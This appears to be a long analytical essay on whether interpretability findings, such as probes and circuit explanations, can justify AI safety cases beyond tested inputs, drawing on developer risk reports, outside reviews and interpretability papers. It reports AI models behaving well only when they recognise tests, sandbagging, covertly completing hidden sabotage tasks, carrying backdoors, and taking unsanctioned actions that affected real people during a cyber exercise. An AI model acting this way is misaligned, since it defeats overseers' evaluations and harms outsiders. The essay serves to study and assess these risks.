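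A probe can succeed on a random network because random layers preserve much of the information in the input. The coding company could therefore check its 95% detection rate by training probes on scrambled copies of the agent. If those probes also caught 95% of the deceptive reports, the wording of the manufactured lies would be enough to identify them, and the company would have no evidence that its probe detects anything about what the agent believes. The probe would still work on the test set, but the company would have lost its best reason to expect it to catch lies with different wording.

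*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many of these failures to the same underlying problem that Méloux and colleagues found, which is that the data often don't determine a unique explanation. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still works if either A or B is deleted, because the other is enough. "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" therefore all pass the usual test of a circuit, and a preference for the smaller circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 helps to break the tie. The output becomes 1, which rules out the claim that B works alone, and the matching experiment on B rules out the claim that A does.

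Defenders of credit can point out that some ambiguity exists only because researchers have asked too few questions. The paper proves that, when at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, further questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. It recommends that researchers report all the surviving explanations, along with their uncertainty and the scope of the claim. In a large network, however, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. The randomisation check also uses no new inputs, so a probe could beat all 100 scrambled copies and still fail on the next customer's code.

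### Finding deception and failing to find it

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, withdrew his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He is fairly optimistic that it could demonstrate misalignment, but he thinks that a failure to find any "tells us little". A researcher can show that a model deceives people with one convincing instance, but to show that it doesn't, they have to be confident of not having missed anything. Nanda asks whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but says he can't be sure.

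In the comments, he said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence outside their distribution on new generations of models. He thought it might be possible within a well-studied domain on a well-studied model.

One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This is clever because it changes the system instead of requiring evidence that covers more. But it is a long way off. Another commenter estimated that existing explanations cover at most about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda added that a reconstruction might include behaviour nobody had noticed, and that many pieces which each make sense could do something unexpected together.

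Nanda may be too generous about positive findings, because methods that find structure in random networks can raise false alarms as well as give false comfort. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people. This concerns persuasion more than truth, but a developer who finds a worrying feature in a model that has shown no bad behavior still has to persuade colleagues to withdraw the product.

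The asymmetry suggests that those who refuse credit should let interpretability raise the estimated risk but never lower it. Taken literally, this policy is inconsistent. If a search has some chance of finding deception, and finding it would raise a reviewer's estimate, then finding nothing must lower the estimate at least slightly. That reduction is compatible with Nanda's "little" but not with zero. Still, nobody has measured how large the reduction should be for a production model, so those who refuse credit can record zero as a cautious convention, which a developer can challenge with better measurements.

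### Google DeepMind's reasons for scaling back

Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it turned away from full reverse-engineering, and several of its reasons support refusing credit beyond the tested inputs. Dictionaries of features leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may take over its work, so the experiment can understate what the component did. Modern agents rely on long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, which a circuit for a single answer doesn't cover. The team had also predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better off-distribution, but they mostly did not.

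The team no longer thinks methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than those that don't. It now judges methods by their results on practical tasks, but warns that these results can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception altogether.

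But the DeepMind team's main example is a problem for anyone who would refuse credit to interpretability but rely on behavioural tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this awareness, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Such interventions can have side effects, which the DeepMind team calls a core difficulty, so the 8% is not a clean estimate of how the model behaves in use, but it was enough to show that the 0% deserved little trust. The result also fits Nanda's asymmetry, because the internal evidence reduced confidence that the model was safe.

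A year later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still listed whether findings generalise to new conditions among the field's open problems in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. They warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they count failure under deployment and false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. This supports refusing credit by default, since a developer can't cite an established result that interpretability findings hold when the distribution changes. It doesn't support relying on behavioural tests instead, however, because Barez and colleagues also say that standard behavioural measures, including red-teaming, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well for strategic reasons while pursuing other goals.

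### An objection from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan draw on safety engineering to criticize the kind of argument that AI safety cases make. They argue that the AI alignment literature presents a system as safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers test how engines cope with bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. The absence of a crash during testing is one piece of evidence among many.

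A clean interpretability result on a finished model fits the problem that Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe. It is one more inspection at the end, and as with any such inspection, the inspector may have looked in the wrong place. The whole-life argument they prefer would include choices about training data and architecture, a log of known hazards, and monitoring that continues until the system is withdrawn. On this view, a developer who wants a safety case to hold in new conditions should rely on how it built and runs the system instead of trying to draw more assurance from the final test.

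The criticism doesn't exclude interpretability. The paper describes a qualitative understanding of a model's internals as a familiar kind of evidence that safety specialists in other disciplines would implicitly endorse. The comparison with aircraft is limited, however, because an aircraft engineer knows what each part was designed to do. Developers of neural networks, as Barez and colleagues point out, specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Careful decisions during development therefore give less assurance about the finished model than they would about a wing, which makes it more important to inspect what training produced.

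### Whether the same rule would disqualify ordinary testing

Agents A and B had the same outputs on the validation set, as well as the same activations apart from a constant zero, so the example counts against behavioural tests as much as against probes and circuits. A rule that gives no credit beyond the tested inputs would make behavioural tests worthless for deployment too, since customers always send something new, and no general-purpose model could ever have a safety case. Nanda accuses people who dismiss behavioural tests while excusing interpretability of an "isolated demand for rigor", and the charge applies equally to people who do the reverse. One commenter on his post noted that two models with identical, safe outputs on every possible input would present no problem. The difficulty arises for every method because any evaluation covers only some of the inputs.

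Someone who refuses credit could accept the consequence and credit neither kind of evidence. The safety case would then have to rest on what the model can't do. Research on AI control aims to keep even a hostile model from causing harm. Another commenter says it works roughly this way, assuming that a model's reassuring answers are worthless and relying mostly on claims that the model can't do a particular thing. This position is coherent for weak models, but it still requires some extrapolation, because developers also learn what a model can't do by trying it on a finite number of tasks. The position gets harder to hold as models improve.

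A more moderate refuser could argue that interpretability needs an extra assumption. A behavioural test measures the harmful output itself, so a reviewer who extends its result to new inputs has to assume that the model will act on them much as it did on the old ones. A reviewer who extends the probe's 95% also has to assume that a high score still means deception on the new inputs. This difference justifies giving the probe less credit, other things being equal. Other things are not equal when the model can recognise a test, because the behavioural evidence then depends on the model acting the same way when it believes nobody is testing it, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do.

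A permanent ban on credit for interpretability is therefore hard to justify without banning too much else. Zero credit is easier to defend as a starting point. A developer who wants more would have to rule out rival explanations, as Joshi and colleagues ask, by testing the model in cases where an Agent A and an Agent B would differ.

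## The case for limited credit within a stated scope

A reviewer can also limit the credit for an interpretability result to the kinds of failure it would have revealed. Anthropic takes this position in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. The report's discussion of sabotage, where a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that uses it, focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model. Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught misaligned goals that are active in a broad variety of contexts, but does not think it would be likely to catch misalignment that stays inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

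### Why a pervasive goal is easier to rule out

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model with coherent misaligned goals pursues them consistently across much of its ordinary use and takes opportunities to avoid discovery. For example, it might routinely check whether a high-stakes task gives it a chance to disable its monitoring. A model with context-dependent misalignment adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. Outside those situations, it neither pursues the goal nor hides it.

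If a goal is active throughout ordinary use, it is active on most of the ordinary inputs that researchers study, so they can try to rule it out without extrapolating to new inputs. This doesn't work for a goal that is active only in a rare situation, just as Agent B lied only when its trigger appeared. Such a goal implies nothing about the inputs the researchers studied.

This argument supports some credit even if those who refuse it are right about untested inputs, but it depends on two conditions. First, researchers have to recognise the goal when it is active, and Anthropic admits that its methods can't yet characterise a model's goals and reasoning comprehensively. Second, the model has to behave under study as it does in ordinary use. A goal can be active in all real work, and so pervasive for customers, but context-dependent for researchers because it is dormant whenever the model suspects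 a test. Anthropic calls this kind of problem the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments.

The gap between "a broad variety of contexts" and "none of the contexts we studied" is also wide. Suppose a goal is active in one context in fifty. If researchers study 20 contexts chosen at random from those in use, there is a 33% chance that at least one activates the goal. With 200 contexts, the chance is 98%. The researchers would still have to notice it. In the passage, Anthropic gives the effort in person-weeks and refers readers to the model's system card for the main findings, but doesn't say how many contexts the researchers studied or how they chose them, so a reviewer can't tell which goals fall inside the scope.

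### How much rests on the investigation

Anthropic's argument about sabotage has four general claims:

- **Claim 1:** A model trained under Anthropic's current practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals.
- **Claim 2:** Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- **Claim 3:** Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of this kind.
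- **Claim 4:** Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily under the existing safeguards.

The sentence about person-weeks belongs to Claim 3. Interpretability is also among the sources for Claim 2. Under Claim 1, Anthropic says a "limited amount" of interpretability work on earlier models gives further reassurance.

One way to judge the weight of the interpretability evidence is to remove it and see what is left. Claim 1 would still have the record of earlier models in use, especially Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's view that its training tasks are too narrow to reward power-seeking. (Anthropic had Opus 4.5 grade the tasks for this, and it scored none above 18 out of 100, though it failed to run on a few.) Claim 2 would keep the simulated scenarios, the monitoring of early use and the external testing. Claim 3 would keep the evidence that Opus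 4.6 is too unreliable to keep a secret. The model got dates wrong and accidentally deleted files. When testers told it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one, it succeeded 18% of the time with its reasoning monitored. Anthropic concedes that this test isn't strong evidence, but a model with that success rate would probably give itself away over many attempts.

So the argument would still hold after the deletion, and Anthropic appears to intend this. It says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them, just as neuroscientists can't yet rule out deception in a person. It relies on several sources that support the same conclusion and regards none of the first three claims as sufficient alone.

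However, interpretability is less dispensable than the number of remaining sources suggests. Much of the other evidence is behavioural, and it is reassuring only if the model could not have behaved well just for the tests. Anthropic ran most of its important behavioural tests both with and without steering to reduce evaluation awareness, so some of the behavioural evidence also depends on interpretability.

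Outside reviewers found Claim 3 the weaker one. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, examined the separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic makes the same claims. METR had non-public evidence from Anthropic and its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete. It agreed that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether the model could have hidden them. It also advised Anthropic to keep some assessment techniques out of all iteration, which would prevent the leak into training that worried Amodei. This advice also matters for a stated scope, because an investigation that would probably catch a pervasive goal in an untouched model may miss one in a model that its developer has repeatedly corrected with the same tools.

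### What covers the untested contexts

A stated scope is useful only if something else covers the risk outside it. In February, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no way to rule out misalignment in scenarios it hadn't tested, and that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would be especially hard to catch. In a mild example of what testing can miss, a simulated business exercise outside the alignment tests brought out somewhat concerning behaviour that the core assessment had not led Anthropic to expect. Anthropic therefore assumes in the rest of the argument that Opus 4.6 may have rare, undiscovered forms of context-dependent misalignment, some of which could arise in settings that matter for sabotage.

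Because of this assumption, Anthropic can't rely on the alignment assessment for the untested contexts, so it relies on security, monitoring and the limits described in Claim 4. Causing a catastrophe through a few acts of sabotage would take a series of subtle and difficult steps, and Anthropic expects Opus 4.6 to be caught before it completes them. This resembles the use of scope in engineering, where an inspection covers certain failures and a barrier has to contain the rest.

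Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the barrier has a gap. The argument about difficult steps doesn't directly address simple misaligned actions spread over many tasks, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research. For those, Anthropic relies mainly on Claims 1 to 3 and case-specific considerations. But these claims are about coherent goals, and Anthropic calls its case against context-dependent misalignment "somewhat weaker". Inspection and the barrier are therefore both weakest against a model that gives less than its best only on certain research topics. In one of Anthropic's model organism exercises, an automated audit missed three of ten planted behaviours, one of which was a passive form of this sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

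In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and made a different argument about untested contexts. It divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Interpretability no longer has its own heading. In discussing earlier models, Anthropic repeats that its limited investigation of their internals provides further reassurance. It also gives less weight to experience with those models, because the jump in capability was larger than before.

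In the update, Anthropic accepts that bad behaviour may survive from early training, or arise by accident from unbalanced data, without showing in every test. It sees no reason to expect such behaviour to be coherent, strategic or covert, so it doesn't expect the behaviour to do significant harm at current levels of capability. The main danger would be a situation that reliably triggers the behaviour and also happens to offer a good opportunity for damage, which Anthropic expects to be rare but possible.

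This argument is about severity, and it would be equally strong without any interpretability evidence. It is plausible for catastrophes that need a long plan. But having "no reason to expect" strategic behaviour is weaker than having evidence against it, and a triggered behaviour may be common once the trigger is present. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a setting. AISI asked a later model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The 95% confidence interval for that one test is about 11% to 35%.

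This may not have been context-dependent misalignment in Anthropic's sense, since the model may simply have pursued its assigned task too aggressively. In February, Anthropic had put that failing in a known category and thought it unlikely to contribute to the catastrophes under discussion. The harm was far short of a catastrophe. Still, a model can affect outsiders without having a hidden long-term goal, and a behaviour that occurs 21% of the time in one setting could look negligible when averaged over ordinary use.

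### The August report's separate claims

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes different kinds of claim about "pervasive" misalignment, which is active across most uses, and context-dependent misalignment. Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist. In Claim 4, Anthropic claims that the expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low. Expected harm combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so Anthropic could believe Claim 4 even if it thought that some such misalignment probably existed.

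The alignment assessment, to which interpretability contributed in February, appears here as Claim 3.4. Based on the assessment, Anthropic calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experience with earlier models supports the same judgment, and two arguments about training each support "somewhat unlikely". Together, these four arguments are meant to justify "very unlikely". That step is sound if the arguments could fail independently, but some of them share a premise. A clean assessment and a clean record of earlier models both lose much of their value as evidence if models can conceal what they are doing. Claim 1 of the August report, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, therefore affects several of the later claims.

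Anthropic is also more confident of containing context-dependent misalignment than the pervasive kind. It judges catastrophic harm from context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated" (Claim 5), but considers this only "somewhat likely" for pervasive misalignment (Claim 6). It is therefore sensible to rely mainly on inspection for pervasive goals, which are easier to find but harder to contain, and more on monitoring for misalignment that inspection may miss. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

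This improves on the February report because a reviewer who doubts that a probe works on unfamiliar inputs can see which claim the doubt affects. The coding company could copy the structure. Its 95% result would support a claim that the agent doesn't routinely lie about failed tests in the kinds of jobs it was tested on. For unfamiliar jobs, the company would make a separate claim about how much damage an undetected lie could do, and support it with code review, limits on what the agent can change and a way to undo its work.

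### Whether the scope survives the verdict

Because a deployment decision is yes or no and a risk report ends in a single rating, a qualification that is clear in the body of a safety case can still be lost from the part that decision-makers use. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reviewer starts with a 2% chance that a model has a pervasive dangerous goal and a 2% chance that it has only a context-dependent one. An inspection that catches 80% of pervasive goals and 5% of context-dependent ones, with no false alarms, finds nothing. The chances fall to about 0.4% and 1.9%, or 2.3% in total. A reader who forgets the scope and applies the 80% to both gets about 0.8%, roughly a third of the correct total.

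In February, the scope was already less clear in the summary. In the summary table, Anthropic says it doesn't believe that Opus 4.6 has dangerous coherent goals or is deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence, and it rates the sabotage risk as "very low but not negligible". The table doesn't mention context-dependent misalignment. "Not negligible" may cover it, but someone who read only the table couldn't know that Anthropic's case against this kind of misalignment was weaker.

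The clearest example of a conclusion stated without its scope comes from April. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Taken literally, this covers every context, tested or not. Yet the evidence in the same document does not rule out unknown behaviour that appears in rare situations and might coincide with an opportunity for harm. Anthropic may have meant that such behaviour would add little to the total risk, but it wrote that no such behaviour exists.

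A summary can preserve a claim's scope with only a few extra words, as two versions of the April document show. In one, Anthropic says it has an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the other, it says it has an achievable path to significant improvement "for at least the alignment failure modes we have identified". With this qualifier, the optimism does not extend to failures nobody has found. Anthropic gives the same overall rating in both versions, "very low, but higher than for previous models".

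The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The change shows that the rating can respond to evidence. But a single rating doesn't show whether the concern is pervasive goals, rare contexts or safeguards, and a reviewer of interpretability evidence would respond to each differently.

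Defenders of a single rating can fairly reply that someone has to combine the evidence, and that the scope of one inspection matters less if other evidence is strong enough to cover the remaining risk. So it is important to know which evidence supports the rating.

### What outside reviewers relied on

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating of "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

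Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for limited credit because Anthropic can give interpretability a narrow scope when monitoring and other safeguards are supposed to contain what it misses. If monitoring is weaker than it looks, the risk outside the scope is larger, even though the interpretability result has not changed.

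The post from Redwood Research takes a similar view of what makes deployment acceptable. It argues that current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely, on priors, to cause a catastrophe. If so, these decisions have hardly tested the middle position. Anthropic could have given its internal investigations twice as much credit, or none, and probably reached the same rating. The amount of credit will start to affect decisions when limited capability is no longer enough to make a catastrophe unlikely, and by then the model will also be better at concealment.

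OpenAI shows that a developer can state what its evidence covers without giving interpretability a prominent role. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches, with what each can reveal and where it falls short: fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring in training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. None of these depends on reading a model's activations, although an auditor could use such methods. The monitoring includes simulations of deployment, which directly address the mismatch between test inputs and real ones. Anthropic hopes that internal evidence will reveal goals that behaviour conceals, while OpenAI's approaches put more of the effort into observing behaviour under conditions closer to actual use.

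Both companies still ask outsiders to trust a lot of judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Anthropic is more candid than most in its sentence about person-weeks, which names a kind of failure the work would miss. But the sentence is still too loose by Cotra's standard, because an outsider can't show that "likely, though not certain" was wrong without knowing roughly what probability Anthropic had in mind and which contexts its researchers studied.

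### How much of the risk lies outside the scope

Even a precisely stated scope may leave out most of the danger. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asked other researchers whether existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable disaster, comes mainly from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals or from AIs that have them only very rarely. RohanS is about 90% confident that present AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If so, RohanS sees about an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, but still thinks misalignment would carry more than a 10% chance of existential disaster because of what the AIs would do on the tiny minority of inputs.

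Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs with consistently bad goals. He thought rare lapses matter because they make it considerably more likely that the world ends up with such AIs, though he was not confident about the size of the effect. On his view, an investigation that would probably catch a pervasive goal addresses most of the danger, so a clean result should have some influence on the verdict. If RohanS is right, the same result is mostly evidence about models that were unlikely to be the problem, and the developer would do better to spend the next several person-weeks looking for contexts it has not tried.

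## Whether circuit explanations hold on new inputs

A developer looking for misalignment in contexts it has not tested would like to reuse its existing explanations there. Generous and sceptical reviewers first disagree about whether it can. An explanation of the modular addition network covered every input, but a formula defined that task. With language, researchers have to find an explanation on one set of inputs, then change the inputs and check whether it still matches the model. The case they have studied most closely is a simple task in an old, small model.

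### A circuit for picking the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. The model had to supply the last word of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

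According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one. They traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

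To test the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's margin. A harder test showed that the explanation had gaps even on the sentences it was built from. The team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared their margins. The margins stayed close when the team chose the heads at random, but a search for the worst combinations found some where the margins differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original margin.

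The circuit explanation nevertheless led to a correct prediction about other sentences. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence was about John, the name already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the rise. Understanding the mechanism helped the team find a weakness that the original test set could not show, although they concede that someone could have found it without the circuit.

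The explanation fit GPT-2 medium, the next size up, less well. In a preliminary look, the team again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### The same circuit on altered prompts

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined the confusing sentences more closely. They wrote 200 prompts of the original kind, 200 with one extra mention of Mary ("Mary was happy") and 200 with two. Taken literally, the three-step procedure can't answer either altered kind, because it discards both names. The team ran the full model and the 26-head circuit on all three sets:

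| Prompts | Margin of the full model | Margin of the circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| One extra mention | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Two extra mentions | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The written explanation predicted that the model would fail, while the isolated circuit predicted almost no effect. Both were wrong: the model still favored the right name, but its odds fell from about 33 to 1 to about 8 to 1 with one extra mention and about 3 to 1 with two. The 0.895 measured on the original prompts gave no indication of this.

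The circuit did too well because of how researchers isolate circuits. In the original sentences, only "John" occurs twice, so only the connection from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads had much effect. Wang and colleagues kept that connection and replaced the others with average values. In the altered prompts, "Mary" also occurs twice, and in the full model the second "Mary" sends those heads a signal that works against the right answer. The isolated circuit never receives that signal, so it always suppresses "John", which happens to be correct. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and describe it as a by-product of the test that isn't part of how the full model solves the task.

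They then used the original method to search for new circuits on the altered prompts. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 old connections, plus 10 or 20 new connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". These circuits reproduced a little under four-fifths of the model's margin. They also found that the model does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, and traced this to a head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The three-step explanation doesn't include this rule.

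Both sides can cite this result because they want different things from an explanation. Those who would give credit can point out that the heads stayed the same and that the old connections make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits, so a monitor attached to those heads would still be in the right place. Opponents want to know what the model will do, and the circuit overstated the margin by a factor of 2.6 with two extra mentions.

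The timing of the discovery also supports the sceptic. Nainani and colleagues discovered the reuse by studying the new prompts, and nobody could have found the ten extra connections in the original sentences, which contained no second "Mary". The shift was also mild, since one or two short sentences in the same style are a much smaller change than moving from a test set to a customer's code.

### Simplified copies of a model

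An isolated circuit is one kind of simplified copy of a model. Another kind keeps every component but reduces the detail in the numbers each one works with. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well copies of this second kind predict the original model on new inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open, which the attention head in its second layer does. They then made a simplified copy of the model by compressing the numbers this head uses for matching, keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With as few as four dimensions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar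 patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often made different predictions. The copy seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for the harder cases.

A second simplification, which forced the head to attend only to its single best match, would instead have led a reader to overestimate the model. The simplified model agreed with the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Since two simplifications of the same head can err in opposite directions, a reviewer can't correct for the problem by lowering every estimate by a standard amount.

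Friedman and colleagues repeated the compression on four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the original model's prediction was right, the compressed copies agreed with it more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was larger for predictions that need exact information from earlier in the file, such as which bracket to close or which variable name to repeat. Compressing one head, which appears to copy earlier text, cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference to agreement, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket.

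These models are tiny, and the team simplified one head at a time. But the hypothetical coding company would face the same shift whenever a customer used a language missing from its test reports. Keeping track of which tests failed is also more like repeating a variable name than predicting a space.

### Labels that change with the data

An explanation also needs labels for its parts, and these labels can depend on which texts researchers use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels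 described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

This was typical. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions, and 14% of the lists of random sentences.

This happens because BERT places each collection of sentences in its own region of the activation space, and sentences that are close together tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to share something, whether or not the model uses that direction. Each pattern was real within its collection but poor evidence of what the neuron would respond to elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily. In the novels, 27% of the neuron-word pairs they examined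 showed such a trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

They recommended testing every interpretation on several data sets. This catches labels that hold in only one of them, but a label that holds in four data sets could still fail in a fifth.

### Patches that work through an unused pathway

With activation patching, the problem can arise even when the prompts don't change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a small network. It takes a number *x*, stores three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals *x*. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

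Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two stored numbers equally. Their sum changes from 1 to 5, its value in the other run, while their difference stays at 1. The stored numbers therefore change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the irrelevant first number to activate the second, which is never active in normal use. As a result, the researcher seems to have found where the network stores its input, but has not.

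Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. They searched one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for a direction that recorded which name came first. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this layer. Patching the direction reduced the model's margin by 46.7%, yet patching the whole layer didn't reduce it. When the team removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the margin by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and removing the corresponding part only lowered this reduction to 127.5%.

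Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They show that the third number in the small network also fails the check, even though it plainly produces the output, because only 20% of its patch's effect remains after the removal. They add that the suspicious patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, arguing that several components often perform a task together, so one that shifts half the margin is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

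The two teams mostly agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found a strong effect in the residual stream and a very weak one in the feed-forward layer. For a safety case, their objection means that an explanation that fails the check needs further experiments but isn't refuted by that failure alone. The original finding still matters because a prediction about new inputs depends on the pathway the model uses when nobody intervenes.

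### Attribution graphs and larger models

Most of these results are now dated, since researchers have moved on to larger models and partly automated tools. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a "replacement model", in which a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses a small number of active features. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how these features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

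*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, and reported that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction reflects the researchers' own judgement and doesn't measure accuracy. A reviewer who sees only the successful graphs couldn't tell how often the method had produced nothing useful. Each graph explains a single prompt, so a developer needs further evidence before applying it even to a rephrasing of that prompt.

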